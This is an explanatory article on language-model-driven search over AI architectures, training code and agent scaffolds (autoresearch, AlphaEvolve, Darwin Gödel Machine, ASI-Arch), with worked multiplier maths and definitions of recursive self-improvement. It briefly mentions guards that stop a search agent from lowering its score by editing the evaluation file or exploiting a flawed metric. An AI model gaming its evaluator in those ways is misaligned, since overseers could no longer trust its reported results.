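# Language models as designers of AI architectures and training code, and early signs of automated AI research

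## What language models are asked to design, and how an improvement is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Since 2023 researchers have also used language models to design neural networks, including other language models. The model proposes a change to a network or to the program that trains it, a computer runs and scores the changed version, and the score determines whether the change is kept.

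Designing architectures and writing training code are part of AI research and development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides that field roughly by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose experiments and interpret odd results. Research engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing and look for efficiency gains. A model that searches for better designs does some of both, because it has to come up with an idea and write a working program.

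### Where each part sits in the code

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The simplified Python below shows the main parts of a program that trains a language model. Text enters the program as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each.

```python
def layer(x, w):                                # architecture
    h = relu(matmul(x, w.up))                   # matmul calls a kernel
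    return x + matmul(h, w.down)

for step in range(10_000):                      # training recipe
    text = next_batch(data)
    scores = model(text[:, :-1])                # guess each next token
    loss = cross_entropy(scores, text[:, 1:])   # loss function
    grads = gradient(loss, model.weights)
    rate = 0.001 * (1 - step / 10_000)          # schedule
    model.weights -= rate * grads               # optimizer
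```

The architecture of a network is the set of operations it performs, their order and their size. Here a designer could replace `relu`, which turns negative numbers into zero, with another function, or make `w.up` wider. Real language models stack dozens of such layers and alternate them with attention, an operation that lets each token use information from earlier ones. This combination is called the Transformer, and architecture searches usually start from it.

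The loss function is the quantity that training minimizes. One such function, cross-entropy, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A designer might add a second term to it. The optimizer, in the last line, is the rule that moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A common variant steps along a running average of past gradients. The training recipe consists of the optimizer, the step-size schedule, the data order, the starting weights and the other settings.

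`matmul` runs a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. A single kernel could do both the multiplication and the `relu`, which would reduce how often the chip accesses its memory. The output should stay the same apart from rounding, and only the running time should change. A tester can therefore check a kernel in seconds against a slower version known to be right. The other edits change what the network learns, so testing whether they help requires a training run.

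Some improvements take more resources to check than others, which is one reason to expect uneven progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI may help most where verification takes few resources, and they class architectures among the parts that take many. They also point out that some parts have limited room for improvement. Kernels that already run at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

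When `data` is a very large body of general text, the loop is called pretraining. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and keeps the architecture, but changes the data and often the loss function, for example to reward correct solutions to math problems.

### From a lower loss to a compute multiplier

Validation loss is the same cross-entropy on text the model never saw in training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.28 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so designers who change how text splits into tokens use bits per byte instead. At four bytes per token, a loss of 3.28 is 4.73 bits per token, or 1.18 bits per byte.

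There are two usual ways to score an improvement. One is to fix the training time and compare the final losses, as in autoresearch, a public program in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script. Every experiment then takes the same time, which is convenient for an automatic search, and a change can lower the final loss either by helping the model learn more from each step or by fitting more steps into the time. The drawback is that few people have a feel for loss values, so it is hard to tell whether a drop from 3.30 to 3.25 is large.

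The other score is the time or computation needed to reach a fixed loss. If the old program takes 60 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 and the new one takes 48 minutes on the same chips, the new one is 60/48 = 1.25 times as efficient. That ratio is a compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same result.

A loss at fixed time converts into a multiplier too, given some knowledge of how the old program improves with more computation. The direct way is to run the old program for longer until it matches the new loss. The cheaper way is to fit a curve to a few runs of different lengths. Loss usually falls along something close to

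L = E + k · C^(−α)

where C is computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and k and α come from the fit. Setting the old program's loss at m times the computation equal to the new program's loss gives

m = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/α).

If E = 1.70, α = 0.15 and the loss drops from 3.30 to 3.25 (invented but plausible numbers), the ratio in the brackets is 1.60/1.55, or 1.032. Raising it to the power 1/0.15 gives a multiplier of about 1.24, so a 1.5% reduction in loss has the same effect as 24% more computation. The result depends heavily on the fit, and with α = 0.10 the multiplier would be 1.37.

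Efficiency multipliers from separate improvements can be multiplied together, as long as the improvements do not fix the same weakness. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by all the multipliers found so far. For example, ten times the computation with methods 2.5 times as efficient gives 25 times the effective compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year. They also collect other estimates. One puts pretraining progress at 3 times per year, and two put progress in the whole process of building a model at 3.5 and 10 times per year. At 3 times per year, the invented multiplier of 1.24 above equals about ten weeks of ordinary progress. Another estimate has pretraining methods improving 1.5 times per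 year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models. If that is right, a multiplier depends on the model size at which it is measured, and a small test run can give a misleading estimate of what a change would do for a large model.

The size of an improvement also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small network and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures are useful for comparing models and people because everyone starts from the same code. They do not mean that Anthropic's own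 large training runs became 52 times faster, since engineers had presumably tuned those already.

### Architecture search before language models, and the first searches with them

Automated design is older than language models. In neural architecture search, a person first fixed the number of slots in a network and listed the operations that could fill each one. Early versions used reinforcement learning. A controller program chose an operation for every slot, and a computer trained the resulting network and used its accuracy as the reward for adjusting the controller. Evolutionary versions kept a population of designs, copied a good one with a random change, trained the copy, and dropped weak designs. Training every candidate took a lot of computation, so much of the later work tried to share training between candidates, for instance by training one large network and sampling smaller ones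 from it. These methods could still only find designs that fit the slots and operations the person had specified.

Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?*, kept the fixed menu of design options but had OpenAI's GPT-4 do the searching. They described the options in plain text, asked for a design, reported its accuracy and asked for a better one, repeating this ten times. One menu had eight slots with three options each, giving 3^8 = 6,561 networks for image recognition, all with known accuracies. GPT-4's results ranked between 8th and 61st. The best of ten random picks would rank about 600th on average, so GPT-4 clearly did better than chance. On another menu, of 5^6 = 15,625 designs, it did worse than the best specialized methods, with 70.9% accuracy against 73.5% on one of the three image sets.

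It is less clear what the ranks prove, because the benchmarks were public and Zheng and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen them in training and was relying on memory. They also ran a harder test with about 7^30 possible designs, too many for anyone to have tabulated. GPT-4's design reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, after a search of 5.6 GPU-days. The nearest rival reached 77.6% after 12 GPU-days. The rival's network also needed 13% less computation per image, so the shorter search is a better result for GPT-4 than the small gain in accuracy. GPT-4 also kept proposing networks that exceeded the limit on computation, even when given a table of computation requirements, and the researchers had to add a second loop that sent those designs back.

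The larger change was to drop the menu. Chen, Dohan and So (2023), in *EvoPrompting*, let a language model write the network as Python code. Their method was evolutionary, with the model in place of the random change:

1. Show the model two existing programs, each with its size and accuracy written above it.
2. Write a third header that asks for 90% of the smaller parent's size and 102% of the better parent's accuracy, and let the model complete the code.
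3. Train each new network briefly and score it.
4. Use the best ones as the next parents, and tune the language model on the rest.

Ten rounds of this produced 1,600 programs, including duplicates and programs that would not train. The score was the validation error times the number of weights, with lower being better. By this score alone, a useless network with 90% error and 100 weights would get 90 and beat a decent one with 10% error and 10,000 weights, which would get 1,000. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and discarded every network above a set error. An evaluator, meaning the program that scores a proposed change, needs such guards more when the search can write any code, because a fixed menu of design choices limits the ways to exploit the score.

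The researchers tested the method on networks that learn to imitate 30 textbook algorithms, such as sorting. The new designs beat the best earlier network on 21 of the 30. On heapsort, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 69.9% with 7% more weights. The design changes were modest. For example, one design took an average where the old network took a maximum, and halved some of the inputs. The count of 21 slightly overstates the method's advantage, because it compares the best of several new designs on each task with a single older network. The search also covered only one component of the network, and the comparison with standard search methods was limited. Still, the same language model did poorly when asked for designs without the evolutionary loop, which suggests that much of the improvement in 2023 came from selection.

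### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Zheng and colleagues already remarked that architecture search could lead to self-improvement. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and complain that the field's vocabulary covers very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to AI doing AI research.

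Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sort public uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" by how strict they are. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Anthropic's essay reserves the term for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet." AISI's *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026, also reserves it for full automation and calls partial automation "AI R&D automation." Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, distinguished in his newsletter that same month between a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup of the laboratories' productivity.

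Other definitions depend on the strength of the feedback. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert requires a closed loop in which each generation brings a bigger gain than the last and friction does not offset the gains. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to be closer to linear. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training computation.

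Evidence that AI does most of a laboratory's research does not establish how fast capabilities will grow. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last, or it could speed up while people still chose every experiment. To study the rate of growth, economists have begun to model how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress.

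From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means that AI improves AI, and the improved AI then does more of the improving. The stronger conditions are called "full automation" and "self-sustaining acceleration". The two searches of 2023 do not count as recursive self-improvement, because an image classifier or a network that imitates heapsort cannot design anything. A language model that writes a faster kernel for training its successor would count if the successor goes on to do more of that work, even if people picked the task and the kernel saves one percent.

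## Running the search: propose a change, train, score, keep or discard

Searches led by language models share a short loop. In its simplest form, shown in Python below, the search keeps only the best program so far and replaces it whenever a changed copy reaches a lower loss.

```python
best = starting_program
best_loss = train_and_score(best)
log = []

while time_left():
    edit = model.propose(instructions, best, log)
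    candidate = apply(edit, best)
    loss = train_and_score(candidate)      # infinite if the program crashes
    log.append((edit, loss))
    if loss < best_loss:
        best, best_loss = candidate, loss  # keep; otherwise discard
```

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) builds this loop from three files. The agent may edit only `train.py`, which contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the code that measures validation loss. The agent must not edit this file because it could lower the loss by changing the test. `program.md` contains instructions in plain English, and is normally the only file that the person running the search edits. A general coding agent such as Claude or Codex reads the instructions and runs the loop itself.

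### From the starting program to the score

Users of AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, typically start the search from a naive program, which leaves room for easy gains. Karpathy started from a well-tuned one, which is a better test of whether the search can find anything that people missed.

Writing the instructions can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes months of work to find the constraints and rewards that would lead to valid solutions. Many of the constraints became clear only after the first results.

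The person running the search has to decide how much of the program to show the model and how large its edits should be. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the lines that the model may change. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the prompt includes only those lines by default, which saves tokens, but Google recommends adding the surrounding code when the program's structure is complex. Large rewrites can reach designs that no series of small improvements would, but small edits make it easier to tell which change improved the score.

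The next step is the proxy run. In autoresearch, every run trains for five minutes, excluding startup and compilation, so the agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. Because the training time is fixed, the agent can compare different kinds of changes, such as a wider network and a smaller batch, and the search favors programs that work best on the chip being used. But Karpathy notes that people with different chips cannot compare their results.

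### Keeping a population: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The loop above is greedy, meaning it always builds on the best program so far. It can get stuck at a program that no single edit improves, even if a better one is a few edits away. Evolutionary searches therefore keep many programs, including some that are not the best. Tree searches keep every attempt along with its parent, and can branch off from an earlier attempt.

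FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, is an evolutionary search for a single function. A person writes the rest of the program and an evaluator, and the search repeats these steps:

1. Draw two earlier versions of the function from a database, favoring high scores.
2. Show them to the language model in order of score and ask for the next version.
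3. Run the program with the new version and score the result.
4. Store the new version if it ran and gave a valid answer.

The database is divided into islands, populations of programs that do not mix. From time to time, the search empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one from a good program on a surviving island. This keeps an early success from taking over the whole database but still lets good ideas spread eventually.

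*AlphaEvolve* (2025) extends the method from single functions to whole programs. In terms of the loop above, a database replaces `best`, and several models take turns:

```python
parent, others = database.sample()
edit = pick(models).propose(instructions, parent, others)
candidate = apply(edit, parent)
score = evaluate(candidate)
if correct(candidate) and ranks_high(score):
    database.add(candidate, score)
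```

Google DeepMind (2025) used a fast model, Gemini Flash, to produce many ideas and a stronger model, Gemini Pro, to produce better ideas. Only correct programs that rank near the top return to the database, which can use islands (separate populations of programs) or a method named MAP-Elites (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by some property, such as length, and keeps the best program in each cell. A short program with a middling score can survive because it competes only with other short programs. The user still has to supply the evaluator, even in Google Cloud's commercial version (*Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*).

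Keeping a population is most practical when each evaluation takes seconds, as it does for many math problems and for kernels, which AlphaEvolve has also sped up. With five-minute training runs on one chip, a night yields about 100 candidates, so several islands would get only a few dozen each. The details of the population also matter less than one might expect. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source search with islands, beat two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems at equal budgets and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9, but no design was best on every problem.

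### Whether the extra machinery helps

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested greedy search on four small problems: writing rules that tell malignant tumors from benign ones, and choosing the settings for an image classifier, a small language model and a method based on decision trees. On two of these Li compared it with simulated annealing, an old method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in the hope of reaching a better one later. If the candidate's score is lower by d, annealing accepts it with probability

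P = exp(−d / T)

where T shrinks by 30% every round, so the search becomes greedier as it goes on.

Greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy on the tumor data after 3.3 rounds, and annealing averaged 94.1% after 6.7. Both scored 0.931 on the decision trees, where 1 is perfect, but greedy search needed about 13 evaluations and annealing 28. Running three agents in parallel, each told to explore a different region, took 33 evaluations and gave the same score. Adding a second company's model did not help either.

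Li's explanation is that annealing was invented for random proposals, and a language model's proposals are far from random. The model draws on prior knowledge of which settings usually work, so its proposals cluster in one region, which usually has only one peak. Two of the three runs on the image classifier ended with the same 16 settings. Most of the improvement also came in the first round. For the small language model, round one added about four points of accuracy and round two added less than half a point.

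These results show that greedy search was about as good for less work, but not that it was better. The gap on the tumor data is two patients out of 114, and Li ran each method only three times. All four problems are also standard ones with well-known good settings, and the model's familiarity with them was a disadvantage on the decision trees, where a purely numerical method scored slightly higher than the agents' average with an unusual combination of settings that none of them proposed. A search for new architectures is more likely to need unusual combinations, so I would not extend Li's conclusion to it without a test.

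Li also tried giving the model only its ten best earlier settings and their scores, without the training logs. In all three runs it missed that one class had about three times as many examples as the other, an imbalance that the agents with access to the logs detected and corrected for. Li also divided the work between agents. One used the training diagnostics to propose changes, and another accepted or rejected them using separate validation data. Nobody looked at the test data until the end.

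But if the model sees every past experiment, the prompt grows with each new one. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, started with a research agent that put the full history of earlier candidates into its prompts. An automatic search over the agent's own code replaced this history with a short summary of recent candidates. The new version also adds up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of candidates crash. Its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of four test suites and 7 times shorter on another.

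In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) also trained the agent during the search, so that it became more likely to propose edits resembling successful ones. The agent sees its last 32 experiments and the five best. Every 30 seconds, a separate module fits a curve to the loss and stops runs that seem unlikely to approach the record. It stopped 54% of runs early. They report a loss of 2.681 bits per byte after about eight hours of searching, compared with 2.734 for a greedy agent without such training and 2.791 for random search. A week of searching brought the loss down to 2.608.

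These numbers are hard to trust. The greedy agent ran on GPT-4o and the trained one on Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference may come from the models. The reported training is also hard to explain, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The losses are far from the roughly 1.0 that autoresearch reaches on what should be nearly the same task. The paper's formula for the benefit of early stopping gives 1.5 times as many experiments, but the text reports 1.35. Stopping bad runs early is sensible, but this paper is weak evidence that it helps and even weaker evidence that training the agent does.

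### What autoresearch found

In an overnight session on one H100, a common AI chip, Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the validation loss by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. In the newsletter article *Auto-research*, adlrocha writes that the largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each update. The agent also set the number of layers to nine, changed a constant in how attention encodes word positions, and added regularization, a pull toward smaller values, to a group of weights that had none.

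Halving the batch size allows roughly twice as many updates in five minutes, so the resulting gain may depend on the time limit. The missing regularization looks more like an oversight, and fixing it is more likely to help in longer runs too.

In a longer session, the agent worked on a 12-layer network for two days and kept about 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried, or 3%. VentureBeat reports that these improvements added up and transferred to larger models. When Karpathy combined them in a 24-layer network, its "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is the training time needed to beat GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests.

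That is a compute multiplier of 1.12, or six to seven weeks of progress at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2. Karpathy gave the time as 3.04 hours in a January note quoted by Willison (2026), so the record had already fallen by a third in the weeks before autoresearch. The agent cut the time by less, but it did so in two days and after the earlier improvements had been made. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, by anwarshamim01, lists a later record of 1.65 hours.

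The transfer is better evidence than the loss in the overnight session, because both the network and the test changed. The leaderboard's rules, available on Mintlify, also require improvements to work at several depths. Faster training with all 20 changes together does not show that each one helps. Removing them one at a time and retraining can test this. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran a similar search, did this and improved its record by about 20 training steps, because some of the accepted changes were hurting performance. The pruning used about 5% of its runs.

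Some gains did not repeat from one session to the next. adlrocha quotes Karpathy's remark that "these things are fragile" but does not say which gains failed to repeat. Users also worried that scoring hundreds of experiments on the same validation text would favor changes that suit that text by chance.

Others soon tried more agents. On the night of March 8, 35 agents on the network of Hyperspace, a startup, ran 333 experiments and shared their successes. When one agent found that a standard way of setting the starting weights cut the loss by 21%, 23 others adopted it within hours. Over 17 hours the agents also arrived at several techniques that human researchers had needed years to develop. The agents had an easier task, because those techniques appear throughout the text that language models learn from and the tiny network they started with lacked them. The experiment does show that many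 agents can coordinate by sharing results. Karpathy expects the large laboratories to use many agents on small models and to test the best ideas on increasingly large ones.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

Kahn (2026) points out in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent in autoresearch improves a small network but doesn't change itself. The loop can also be used to improve the agent. An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, which contains the prompts, the tools, the memory and the rules for what to do next. This program is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit it.

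The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
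2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the copy on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on a further 140 if it is among the best.
4. Add every copy that can still edit code to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0%, on SWE-bench, a benchmark that involves fixing real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, to attempt a task several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. Some of the gain came from the extra computation used for repeated attempts. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

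Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making all the edits, and progress leveled off early. This suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. A version without the archive also did worse, but it always built on the latest working agent, even after a harmful change. A greedy search would have discarded that change, so this comparison does not show whether an archive beats greedy search.

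Srikanth and colleagues applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent improves code for a set of tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

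The original research agent was greedy. The final one chooses among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and balances the strategies that have worked best against those it has tried least. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. This is some evidence against greedy search in long runs, though the shorter prompts may account for much of the gain. Some of the new code has no effect, such as an added rule for choosing the final solution that never changed the choice.

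In that run the engineers' agent, not the improved one, did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested an improved agent in that role, letting it and the engineers' agent each drive the outer loop three times for 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, and more would have cost too much. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that progress on research tasks has not yet led to sustained improvement in the ability to do research.

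Testing the candidates accounts for most of the cost of these searches. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a method that omits these tests. The agent writes seven separate improvements to its own program, reads the resulting code, and combines the parts that fit together into one new version. Simple automatic checks reject versions that do not run. The table compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. All three used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

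| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to select their agents, so their scores there are partly scores on their own training material. On the other two benchmarks, HGM gained about a point or less over the starting agent and DGM fell slightly below it. ELITE gained nine points on one and five on the other. Without the automatic checks, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks dropped to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. As in Li's experiments, most of the gain came early. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted version raised the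 score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the remaining eight rounds added five points.

None of these searches changed the language model. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the program around it, and the searches changed only Σ. A better program helps the model use its existing abilities by giving it better tools, fewer distractions and more chances to catch mistakes. The gains can be large and can carry over to other models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, which evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%.

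But the model limits what the program can achieve. When Ren and colleagues repeated their comparison with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the starting agent solved 33.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved 60.0% before any evolution. To improve the model itself, an agent would have to change the architecture, the data or the training recipe and then carry out a training run. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because of the computation it needs.

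## Designing network architectures

Every candidate architecture needs its own training run, so the searches start with tiny networks and move the best designs up to larger ones. The searches differ mainly in how much freedom they give the language model. Some let it write the code for a layer, while others only let it decide the order of layers that people have designed.

### Genesys: editing one part of a block

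Cheng, Clark and Richardson, in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, describe Genesys, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. Genesys designs the block, the group of operations that a language model repeats from its first layer to its last. The block can contain any code, as long as its output has the same shape as its input so that blocks can be stacked. A new design goes through these steps:

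1. A designer agent picks an earlier design, searches a library of 297 papers on language models, and proposes a change to one unit of the block, such as its attention.
2. Another agent criticizes the proposal.
3. The designer writes the code, and a program checks that training can adjust it, that it is stable and efficient, and that no token receives information from later tokens.
4. A verifier agent chooses which of the finished designs to train, and at what size.

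The check on later tokens is important because a network that can see the next token will predict it almost perfectly. Its loss would be very low, but it would be useless for writing text.

Changing one unit at a time raised the share of attempts that produced a working design by about 86 percentage points compared with prompting a model directly for a design. Direct prompting therefore worked at most about 14% of the time.

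The training runs range from 14 million to 350 million weights, with a smaller budget of runs at each larger size. Cheng and colleagues define the quality of a design B as its average performance over M tests and K sizes:

F(B) = (1 / MK) · Σ_i Σ_j Perf(B, test i, size j)

The formula treats every model size equally, so a good result at 14 million parameters counts as much as one at 350 million. This is a drawback if the aim is to find designs for large models.

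The agents produced 1,162 designs in about 86,000 interactions, or 74 per design, and the system trained 1,062 of the designs. The best ones beat GPT-2's architecture, Mamba2 and other human designs on 6 of 9 common tests. With over a thousand designs to choose from, a few wins could be luck, so this result shows that the designs can compete with human ones, but not that they are clearly better.

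### Linear attention

The best-known architecture search, ASI-Arch, had a narrower target. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones. A text of N tokens needs about N²/2 comparisons, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers S. Each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q. The network stores the value under the key and uses the query to look something up:

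S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

Every token now takes the same amount of work, however long the text is. The disadvantage is that the memory fills up, and values stored under similar keys blur together. DeltaNet, a human design that became practical for large-scale training in 2024, reduces this problem by checking the memory before writing to it:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

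Here S_(t−1) k_t is the value the memory currently returns for the key. The network writes only the difference between the new value and this one, so nothing changes if they already match. β_t sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old one. Mamba2, another human design, instead lets old contents fade, and Gated DeltaNet combines fading with DeltaNet's correction.

### How ASI-Arch searched

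Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, tried to improve on DeltaNet. They first condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into 150 short entries. In each round, an agent takes one of the ten best designs so far as the parent and four of the next forty as examples. It also receives the three entries that best match the shortcomings of an earlier result. The agent then explains its idea and writes the code in one step, which keeps the code consistent with the idea. The main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 for this work.

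Before any training, a language model compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects mere variants. A design that passes trains with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. A debugging agent repairs crashes, and another agent compares the result with closely related designs to work out which change helped. The score that decides which designs become parents is

fitness = ⅓ · [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + judge]

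The first two terms measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and in test accuracy. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that limits the effect of large improvements. The third term is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, simplicity, elegance and efficiency.

A third of the score therefore depends on a language model's subjective judgment, which mattered more as the search went on. After about 900 experiments, the best designs were all on the flat part of the curve, where further improvements in loss hardly changed their scores. Xu and colleagues intended this because they wanted the later search to be broader, but it also means that the search partly selected for designs that looked good to the judge. The judge's scale gave DeltaNet 5 points and Gated DeltaNet the maximum of 10. This may have pushed the search toward gates, which all five final designs rely on.

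The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large improvement usually means information is leaking from later tokens. At the next size up, a stricter test changes the later tokens and checks that the network's processing of earlier ones stays the same. The system stops any run that trains at less than half of DeltaNet's speed.

The exploration took 1,773 experiments and about 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 5.6 GPU-hours per experiment. At this size, 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, and 105 still beat DeltaNet. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

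ASI-Arch outperformed OpenEvolve, a general-purpose open-source search modeled on AlphaEvolve, in large part because more of its code worked. Given the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced about 45 valid designs (37.4%) and OpenEvolve produced about 10 (8.3%). ASI-Arch's lowest training loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below.

### How large the gains are

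The table shows the results for models with 1.3 billion weights. The middle columns give average accuracy in percent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Design | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
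| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. The five designs gained an average of 0.56 points.

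The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. That version reported 106 designs and compared them to move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players and turned out to be strong. The current version has a new title, reports 105 designs and omits the comparison.

One objection to the original claim is that the winners were just lucky, since hundreds of similar designs will differ somewhat by chance. Luck probably affects the exact numbers. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, which accounts for most of its lower average. QA4MRE, a reading test, seems to have 120 questions, since all scores on it are multiples of 1/120. If so, two more correct answers on that test are worth as much as the five designs' average gain of 0.29 points on the new tests.

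But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The designs were ahead in separate training runs at three sizes, and at the largest size all five had lower perplexity than all three human designs. If all eight were equally good, a random ordering would produce this result one time in 56. The best design lowered the loss by ln(17.00/15.77) = 0.075, compared with 0.020 for Mamba2.

The search used the same tests thousands of times, so it may have found designs that suit those tests in particular. The five designs' average gain over DeltaNet did shrink, from 0.77 points on the old tests to 0.29 on new ones, but this is not good evidence of overfitting. Mamba2, which this search did not select, also lost its advantage over DeltaNet on the new tests, going from 0.71 points ahead to 0.13 behind. Compared with Mamba2, the five designs were about equal on the old tests and 0.42 points ahead on the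 new ones.

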